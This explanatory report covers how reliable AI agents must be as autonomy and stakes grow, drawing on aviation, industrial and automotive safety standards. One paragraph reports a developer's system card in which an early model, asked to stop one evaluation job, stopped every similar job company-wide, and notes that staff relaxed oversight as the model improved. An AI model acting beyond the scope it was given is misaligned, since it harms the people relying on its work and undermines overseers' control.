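# How reliable AI systems must be as they are given more autonomy and higher stakes

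## How error rate, number of actions and cost per error combine into harm

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move money. Whenever the models improve, someone has to decide how much of that work a person should still approve. How reliable an agent needs to be depends heavily on that decision, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor can still do more harm if people let it act more often or on more valuable things.

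For example, a retailer might use an AI assistant to read complaints and draft 1,000 refunds a month. The assistant gets 4% of them wrong, and a clerk reads every draft before the retailer pays. A year later, the retailer buys a better system that gets only 1% wrong. Because of this improvement, it stops having the clerk check drafts and lets the system issue 20,000 refunds a month by itself.

The figures are invented, but Amazon sells both arrangements. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that agents in Amazon's call-centre software could use outside tools, whether they assist employees or serve customers directly. The customer-facing agents can process refunds "without requiring human intervention". PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that Amazon has since added to its range of agents.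 Wrong refunds are a realistic worry. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all of them.

### The terms

Delegation means letting a system act or decide without a person approving each step. The retailer delegated nothing to its first assistant and everything to its second. Delegation can also be partial. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, places "human-out-of-the-loop" systems, which act with no human involvement, at the far end of the range.

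The error rate is the share of actions (or of tasks, where the text says so) in which the system does something wrong. The action count is the number of actions it takes in the period considered, and the consequence is the harm done by one error, in money, injuries or some other stated unit. The number of errors alone does not give the error rate. Ten wrong refunds in a month is an error rate of 20% if the system issued fifty refunds, but 0.01% if it issued a hundred thousand. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) complain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that records of AI failures rarely include the number of actions, so the counts can't be converted into rates.

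Capability, accuracy and reliability are different things, though the words are often used as synonyms. Capability is whether a system can ever do the task, accuracy is how often it does, and reliability is whether it does so every time and how it fails when it doesn't. If an agent gets the same complaint ten times and works out the right refund once, it has the capability. If it does so eight times, its accuracy on that complaint is 80%. Two agents can both be 99% accurate over a month's work but fail differently. One goes wrong only on orders paid in foreign currency, usually by a few dollars. The other can go wrong on any order and occasionally sends thousands of dollars to a stranger. The retailer can send foreign-currency orders to a clerk and trust the first agent with the rest, but the second has no such simple fix. This is roughly why Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that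 succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Engineers add that a reliability claim must state the period and operating conditions it covers. Pan and colleagues also ask for a definition of failure and for evidence, which is no longer valid once the model or its tools change.

People who work on reliability measure it in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The retailer's new system has two nines. In *New Paper*, a summary of their research for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that autonomous work with high stakes needs three to five nines before how a system fails stops mattering. They also expect each nine to be about as hard to achieve as the one before. They present both claims as judgements.

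The remaining terms are easier to take in with the refund agent in view.

| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One action in a longer task, such as one tool call or one calculation | Looking up the order |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability | If it settles half of the complaints that take a clerk an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour |
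| Hazard rate | The chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far | The chance that the next lookup goes wrong when all the earlier ones went right |
| Consistency | Whether an agent gets the same outcome when the same task is run again | Same complaint, same refund |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often the system is right | Of the refunds it is 90% sure about, 90% are right |
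| Discrimination | The ability to give lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones | The wrong refunds are the ones it marks as doubtful |
| Common-cause failure | The failure of several components or copies at once for one shared reason | A misleading line in the returns policy makes every copy overpay |

### From error rate to harm, and back

Expected harm is the action count times the error rate times the average consequence per error:

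H = N × p × C

The third factor, cost per error, depends on how many errors are caught, because a caught error costs very little. Under the old arrangement, the assistant produced 40 wrong drafts a month. Suppose the clerk caught nine in ten, so that four went out, and each of those cost $50. The average cost across all 40 errors was then $5. Without the clerk, every error goes out and the average rises to $50.

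| | Drafts for approval | Issues refunds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month (N) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 4% | 1% |
| Average consequence per error (C) | $5 | $50 |
| Expected harm per month (H) | $200 | $10,000 |

So the error rate fell to a quarter and the harm rose fiftyfold. Volume multiplied it by twenty and the missing clerk by ten.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm at the given level of automation, times the severity of that harm. Removing human approval raises the second probability even if the model stays the same. The paper's example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 installed software with a configuration error that activated dormant code. The system traded by itself for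 45 minutes before anyone stopped it and lost $440 million. The paper calculates that tighter oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, but that figure depends on an assumed 15% chance of harm under oversight, so it illustrates the formula but is little evidence of what would have happened at Knight.

Harm also depends on how much an action can affect and how much of the damage someone can undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the way banks estimate loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (the records, accounts or dollars within the action's scope). It reduces severity by a fraction equal to the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If the retailer notices half of its wrong refunds in time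 and can reverse 40% of those, it recovers a fifth of the money, and the average cost of a $50 error falls to $40.

For someone deciding what to delegate, the formula is more useful turned around. Fix the harm that is acceptable, and the tolerable error rate follows:

p = H / (N × C)

If the retailer wants to lose no more than the $200 a month it lost before, the new system may get $200 / (20,000 × $50) of its refunds wrong, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Its actual error rate is 1%, fifty times that. If the retailer can accept losing $1,000 a month, the tolerable error rate is 0.1%, which means 99.9% reliability, or three nines. It could also keep the current system and limit it to 400 unsupervised refunds a month, which would keep the average loss at $200. Whether 99% reliability is good enough therefore depends on the number of actions, the cost of each error and how much harm is acceptable.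 These figures are averages, so they are a poor guide where a few errors are ruinous or many happen together.

### How fast the error rate has to fall

Harm falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of actions times the cost per error (N × C) grows. In the refund case, N × C grew 200-fold while the error rate fell fourfold, so harm rose 50-fold.

The same condition applies to steady trends. Suppose the number of actions doubles every six months and the cost per error doubles every twelve. After a year there are four times as many actions and each error costs twice as much, so N × C has grown eightfold. To keep harm level, the error rate must fall to an eighth over the same year, which means halving every four months. In general, the error rate's halving rate must equal the sum of the two doubling rates, here 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 per month. Halving every four months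 adds one nine of reliability about every thirteen months. If the error rate halved only every six months, harm would still double each year. The rates in this example are hypothetical, and the real trends in error rates, action counts and stakes have to be measured.

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that where errors are severe, light oversight is not justified merely because the AI errs less often than people do, a common defence of automation. The absolute number of consequential failures matters in such cases, and it rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Volume can jump suddenly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. To keep the number of faulty applications steady, the share with faults would have had to fall by 63% in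 a month.

### Why better systems get more to do

It would be convenient if people responded to a better system by leaving everything else alone. They don't, and often they have good reasons.

If checking a draft costs $1 of the clerk's time, checking was worthwhile with the old assistant. An unchecked draft would have cost the retailer $2 on average (4% of $50), and the clerk prevented nine-tenths of that, or $1.80. With the new system, the clerk would prevent only 45 cents of harm per draft. Checking all 20,000 refunds would cost $20,000 and save $9,000. On these numbers the retailer is right to drop the clerk, even though monthly harm is fifty times what it was. Total harm can therefore rise even when the decision to delegate was sound, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal that rise.

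Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a fuller version of the clerk's problem, in which a worker chooses how long to look for a defect in an AI's draft. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets defects through at the same 0.85%, however good or bad the system is, because the worker spends less time checking a better system. Even without any misjudgment, the number of escaped defects rises with the volume if the worker uses the time saved to handle more drafts.

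Full autonomy is harder to justify when one error can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. It assumes that this harm grows with the share of unreviewed actions, because one unnoticed error can corrupt the next action. When the harm per action is about 0.3 times the cost of review, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. At 0.8 times, it leaves 8% unreviewed, and once the harm exceeds the review cost, it leaves none. The retailer's ratio is 0.5, so the same formula and assumed rate of spread would leave a third of its refunds unreviewed. Errors probably spread less between refunds than that rate assumes, and with no spread, full autonomy would again be the cheapest policy.

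All of this assumes that whoever decides what to delegate knows the error rate and bears the consequences of errors, but often neither is true. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows that workers delegate too much when delegating saves them effort and the organisation bears the consequences of mistakes. Overrating the system has a similar effect. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs that another AI had drafted. When told that the drafter erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The test was small and involved software, so it can't settle how people behave, but Naito cites similar findings about human reviewers, who check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them.

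Anthropic described this whole pattern in the April 2026 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It called the model the best-aligned it had released, but said the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but whose clients want harder climbs. Company staff had found the model unusually dependable, so they used it widely, with more access and less supervision than earlier models got. Its reckless actions were rarer but tended to have bigger consequences. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job that anyone in the company was running. This is a developer's account of a few dozen incidents, nearly all involving versions that it later retrained, so it can't give a value for any term in the formula.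 But it is direct evidence that a developer's own staff relax their oversight of a model as it improves.

Anyone deciding how much to delegate to an AI system needs to know how much harm is tolerable and what failure rate that implies, whether an industry standard sets the rate or somebody has to choose it. If the task has many steps, they also need to know how reliable each one must be. They have to judge how well success rates on short tasks predict success on long ones, and how much testing would show that failures are rare enough. It also matters whether the system fails in the same places each time, whether its confidence drops when it is wrong, and whether anyone will notice the remaining errors. They need to know when multiplying failure rate by consequence gives the wrong answer, and whether limits on damage or extra checks can reduce the reliability the task demands. They then have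 to decide in what stages autonomy should grow and what evidence each stage requires, and to find out whether reliability is improving faster than the volume and stakes of delegated work are growing.

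## What failure rates aviation, industrial and automotive standards require

Standards in aviation, industry and car manufacturing tie the severity of a failure to the rate at which it may happen. Engineers who design flight controls, chemical plants or car steering therefore have more guidance than the retailer with the refund agent, which had to decide for itself how much loss to accept. The best known of these rates is aviation's one in a billion. Whether it suits an AI system depends on what it measures, how regulators arrived at it and which kinds of failure it covers.

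### Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an accepted way to show that a large airliner's systems are safe. The manufacturer lists every "failure condition", meaning a state, caused by failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. It then sorts the conditions by how much harm they would do, and the severity of each determines how often it may occur.

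| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
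| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same classes in CS-25, its rules for large aircraft. Each step up in severity cuts the permitted rate a hundredfold, a ratio set by convention rather than measurement. Expected harm per hour would be the same in every class only if each class were about a hundred times as bad as the one below it, which would make a catastrophe about a million times as bad as a minor failure.

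The rate is an average over the whole life of an aircraft type. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. A failure condition with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 7% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition to occur in the life of the type.

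The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator reckoned that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. It estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, so it wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour between them. Proving that would have meant adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition on the aircraft, which was impractical. The regulator therefore assumed that there were no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

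10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The hundred was a convenient guess. Sassofia (2024), a training company's summary of the European rules, notes that regulators assumed it "arbitrarily".

The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for all the systems on the aircraft together is a hundred times higher. If added critical functions gave an aircraft 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each would have to meet 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the total the same. When the FAA first assigned probabilities in 1982, it wanted to make sure that adding safety-critical systems would not make catastrophic accidents more likely. It has nevertheless kept the Concorde values ever since, because it considers that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Anyone who applies 10⁻⁹ to an AI system should also ask how many different ways the system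 could cause a catastrophe, and divide the total allowed probability among them.

Besides meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The rules count any set of failures as a single one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Designers therefore reach 10⁻⁹ by combining parts that are much less reliable. If a backup has a one in a thousand chance of having failed unnoticed, the main part may fail once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. A good calculation does not outweigh experience showing that the failure can occur. The FAA says its values are not targets for the accident rate, and it sets no probability for pilots' mistakes because it does not consider it feasible to quantify them.

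### Industrial safety: per demand or per hour

Makers of machinery and process plants use IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that keep equipment safe, or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 applies to "safety functions", such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and has two scales for doing so.

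| Level | Probability of failing when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The per-demand scale is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. An emergency shutdown, for example, may sit idle for a decade but must work when it is needed. The per-hour scale is for functions that act more often or all the time, such as a speed limiter on a machine, where any failure soon causes harm. The two columns line up because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that has to act once a year and fails one time in 1,000 fails to prevent about one accident per 10 million hours.

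An example with invented figures shows how a company gets from a hazard to a SIL. A chemical reactor overheats about once in ten years because its cooling fails. A relief valve prevents a rupture 99 times in 100. A fifth of the time, an operator is close enough for a rupture to be fatal. Without further protection, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year. The company will tolerate at most 0.000001 a year. It adds an automatic shutdown, which may fail in at most 0.000001 / 0.0002 = 0.005 of cases, or one in 200, and so must meet SIL 2.

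Now suppose the company hands temperature control to an AI system, which increases the reactor's output by running it closer to its limits. The shutdown has to act ten times a year instead of once a decade, so the per-hour scale applies. If the shutdown breaks, the next overheating will come within weeks, so the company has to assume that each breakdown leads to an overheating that the shutdown doesn't stop. With the relief valve and the operator as before, the company can tolerate 0.000001 / (0.01 × 0.2) = 0.0005 breakdowns a year, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3. The safety function has to be more reliable because the AI system triggers it more often, even though the AI system is not part of the safety function and may control temperature better than the old controller did.

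IEC 61508 also limits how low a failure rate the company may claim for its controller. Unless the company develops the controller as a safety system, it may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years. Even for a dedicated safety system, the lowest rate anyone may claim is the bottom of the SIL 4 range.

AI developers usually report errors per task or per action, so comparing them with these standards requires converting the units. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls as measures of an AI system's use, and the choice can make the same error rate look strict or lax. The refund agent issues 20,000 refunds a month, or about 27 an hour. At its tolerable error rate of one in 5,000, it would issue a wrong refund about every 180 hours, more than five times the rate that aviation permits for a minor failure. The three to five nines that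 Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect high-stakes autonomy to need are also per task, so they can't be compared with aviation's nine nines per hour without knowing how many tasks the agent does in an hour.

### Cars: what happens when nobody can take over

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, accounts for the human's ability to intervene when setting requirements. Engineers rate each malfunction in each driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure measures how often the car is in that situation and runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C1 means at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm and C3 means fewer than 90% could.

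The ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the digits in the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower total, or any rating of zero, requires only ordinary quality management. The level does not depend on the probability that the part will fail, because it is supposed to limit that probability.

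A lane-keeping system might steer a car out of its lane on a motorway. The harm could be fatal (S3) and motorway driving is common (E4). If the system steers so gently that nearly every attentive driver could overpower it, controllability is C1, the total is 8 and the level is B. If the same system steers just as gently in a car where nobody is watching the road, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to D, because no person is ready to correct it. The hardware target then falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. (Level C has the same target as B, and A has none.) Safety mechanisms must also cover at least 99% of the faults that could defeat the function by themselves, up from 90%.

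The level D target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is ten times looser than aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, and cars are driven for far more hours than aircraft are flown. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which is 110 billion hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. If every car had one function that failed exactly at the target rate, there would be about 1,100 failures a year, though not all of them would hurt someone. The target stays the same however many cars are on the road, so a company that wants to limit total harm has to multiply the rate by the hours its cars are driven.

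Many accidents happen without any component failing. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. No component had broken, so a hardware failure rate, however low, would not have covered the accident.

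ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for weaknesses in the system's specification or capabilities, and for "triggering conditions", the circumstances in which a weakness causes harm, such as low sun blinding a camera. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver expecting an assistance system to drive the car on its own. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Design changes reduce the known hazards, while testing and road driving are meant to uncover unknown ones and show that few remain. Each manufacturer must set and defend its own acceptance criterion, because ISO 21448 does not give a universal rate like 10⁻⁸.

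### Why software gets a process instead of a number

The numerical targets work for hardware because parts wear out or break at random. A manufacturer can run thousands of copies of a component, count the failures and get a rate. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the input that triggers it occurs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They instead set out a rigorous development process for finding and correcting mistakes, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

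DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level: 71 at A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The objectives include writing requirements, coding, testing and tracking versions. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, although the permitted hardware failure rate differs a hundredfold. Level A is stricter than the count suggests, because more of the checking has to be independent and the tests have to exercise the program's logic more thoroughly. A level A certificate therefore shows that the developer took the precautions the industry considers appropriate when failure would be catastrophic,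 but it is no evidence that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

In cars, a higher Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) also requires both stricter design and validation work and a lower probability of hardware failure, according to O'Brien's (2025) slides for the certification company exida. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states, so the FAA accepts a development process instead.

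*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way of certifying AI, reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. I don't think this proves that certified software is harmless.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software did what its requirements specified, and checking code against its requirements does not reveal whether the requirements themselves are wrong. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic one did not apply. Congress later told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots'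 response times more clearly, and the 2024 circular carries out that instruction.

### Why a learned model fits neither scheme

A machine-learning model's errors are neither random hardware faults, since the model doesn't wear out, nor programming mistakes in the usual sense. Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a neural network can't be traced this way. Its behaviour comes from training data and millions or billions of numerical weights, which no requirements document specifies. If the model misreads a sign, an inspector can't trace the error to a faulty line of code.

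The same paper objects that a model can give different outputs for the same input, which defeats tests that rely on repetition. This is true of language models that pick their words partly at random, but Pai notes that a trained image detector that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. The bigger obstacle is that nobody can list in advance the inputs a model will get wrong, even if its outputs are repeatable.

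Pai's solution is to give the model a failure rate after all. Its errors are systematic, but the inputs arrive more or less at random, so the model fails at a rate equal to the share of inputs in service that it gets wrong:

failure probability = sum of the probabilities of all inputs that produce a wrong answer

A failure rate depends on both the model and the conditions it operates in, so a reliability claim has to include those conditions. If a detector fails only in snow, its failure rate in Helsinki doesn't help predict how often it will fail in Singapore.

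Pai uses this definition to derive a requirement for a neural network from an aviation target. The network detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn a distracted pilot. Because the pilot is still the main safeguard, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Part of that limit is reserved for failures in other parts of the system. The share for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the detector may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

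The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If errors on different images are independent, the binomial formula gives 12.4% as the largest share of images the network can miss while the whole function still meets its 99.98% requirement. Pai rounds this down to 10% for a margin, so the network must find the sign in only 90% of images (one nine).

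This result depends mostly on the assumption that the network's errors on different images are independent. If missing the warning would be catastrophic and the allowance were a million times smaller, the same formula would still let the network miss about 1.6% of images, so its miss rate would only have to fall roughly eightfold. That is implausible, because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, seconds apart, and whatever hides the sign in one is likely to hide it in the next. If the errors always occurred together, a network that misses 10% of images would miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the original allowance.

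Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set the requirement. Testers must then check the system on realistic image sequences. This is reasonable as long as they measure the miss rate per sign as well as per image, since a network can meet the 10% limit per image and still miss far too many signs. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing nearby resembles a No Entry sign, so Pai calls the resulting requirements too optimistic. The calculation is still a useful model for other AI systems because it shows each assumption that connects a tolerable accident rate to an accuracy score. Confirming the rate through testing is a separate problem, and is much harder at 10⁻⁹ than at 10⁻³.

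### Extending the standards to machine learning

Standards bodies in all three industries are trying to close this gap. So far they have produced more guidance than binding requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a specification rather than a full international standard, covers AI in road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to a machine-learning system that detects objects for a car. The developer follows a safety lifecycle for the AI component and uses the results to build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the component is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and does not replace their targets with a single error rate for models.

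For industry in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The reactor example is the second case. The AI system controls the temperature and a conventional shutdown protects the operator, so the company can calculate the shutdown's failure rate in the usual way. If the AI system also decided when to shut down, the company would need evidence about the model itself. TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance but imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains.

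Its successor, TS 22440, is supposed to set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes the first part as requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments on it closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

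European aviation has gone furthest towards actual rules. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that it covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and leaves generative AI for later. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would bar systems that continue to learn in service from safety-related work. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, noted that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised its work for Asian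 and Pacific regulators and listed only the first proposal.

Another principle in that summary applies to the refund clerk. If people fully and independently verify an AI tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without checking it, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA warns, however, that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust the system too much or too little. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

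In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. Comments closed in August. The agency has also been working on individual approvals. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with its safety assessed continuously once in service.

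In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the difficulty that AI systems acquire their abilities by learning, not through design. In a report published by the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues test one approach on an AI system that helps line an aircraft up with a runway. They build the safety case from "overarching properties", broad claims that a developer must justify, instead of a fixed list of process steps. An international industry committee has also been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, but Pai reported in mid-2025 that it was still unpublished.

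Until such standards are in force, the safest way to use a model in a critical system is to rely on components outside the model for the critical guarantee. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes architectures in which safety monitors, built by traditional methods, limit what the whole system can do. It also warns that systems which adapt during use would be much harder to certify. A company can put similar monitors around a language-model agent, but none of these documents gives a permitted error rate for the agent.

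## Setting a target where no standard gives a number

Most AI agents do work for which neither standards nor the law set a permitted failure rate. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. Someone therefore has to choose a target, and they can base it on how well people do the job, a limit on deaths across society, how much error the particular use can tolerate, or the cost of having a person check. These methods can give targets that differ a hundredfold for the same system.

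### Matching human performance

The most intuitive target is that an AI system should do no worse than the people it replaces. If it does the same amount of work, makes mistakes as often and causes as much damage with each one, nobody is worse off on average. UN News (2026) reported that new international rules apply this idea to driving by requiring automated systems to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

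That can be a very high bar. Alyssa Vance, who had worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs, estimated how high in the 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents*. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, then

1 death / (100,000,000 miles × 100 decisions per mile) = 1 fatal error in 10 billion decisions

This is ten nines (Vance wrote eleven by mistake). For comparison, the best models at reading handwritten digits got about 99.9% right, or three nines. Vance called the figures rough, but was confident that any version of the calculation would show that people were many orders of magnitude more reliable than AI was then.

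The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it. A developer doesn't need to count decisions, though, because they can compare deaths per mile for people and machines directly.

A more serious problem is that the estimate counts only the errors that killed someone. One reader of the essay objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with another decision, as when someone who drifts out of a lane steers back. If one bad decision in 10,000 is fatal, drivers err once in a million decisions, which is six nines rather than ten. The digit-reading score counts every misread digit, whether or not it matters, so Vance is comparing a death rate with an ordinary error rate. Another reader attributed some of the low death rate to engineers, who design roads and cars so that mistakes do less harm. An AI driver would benefit from the same design, though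 perhaps less, since it was meant for human mistakes.

Readers also complained that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Roughly 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver, so leaving drunk drivers out would lower the death rate by less than a third, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Whether to leave them out depends on whom the machine replaces. A robotaxi that replaces a sober taxi driver should be at least as safe as that driver. If drunk people also take cheap robotaxis instead of driving, drunk drivers belong in the comparison.

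Outside driving, the human baseline is often a guess. Vance estimated that McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, that a news story about an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer appears about once a year, and that a tenth of such incidents make the news. That gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. If only one incident in 10,000 makes the news, the rate is one in 2.5 million. A company that wants to use a human baseline will usually have to measure it by giving people and the AI system the same cases and grading both the same way.

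### Limiting deaths across society

A regulator can instead start with the harm society will tolerate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, this is one death per 300 million miles, a third of the US rate that Vance used. The limit is a hundred times looser than aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, but it covers deaths from every cause.

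The number appears only in a footnote, and the Commission took it from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it is another human baseline. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, stress that it is only an example. Manufacturers may use other measures, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip, if they can show that their vehicles are no more dangerous than comparable services. The figure does not account for how well careful drivers do, which manufacturers must consider where they have the data. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by ordinary vehicles, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

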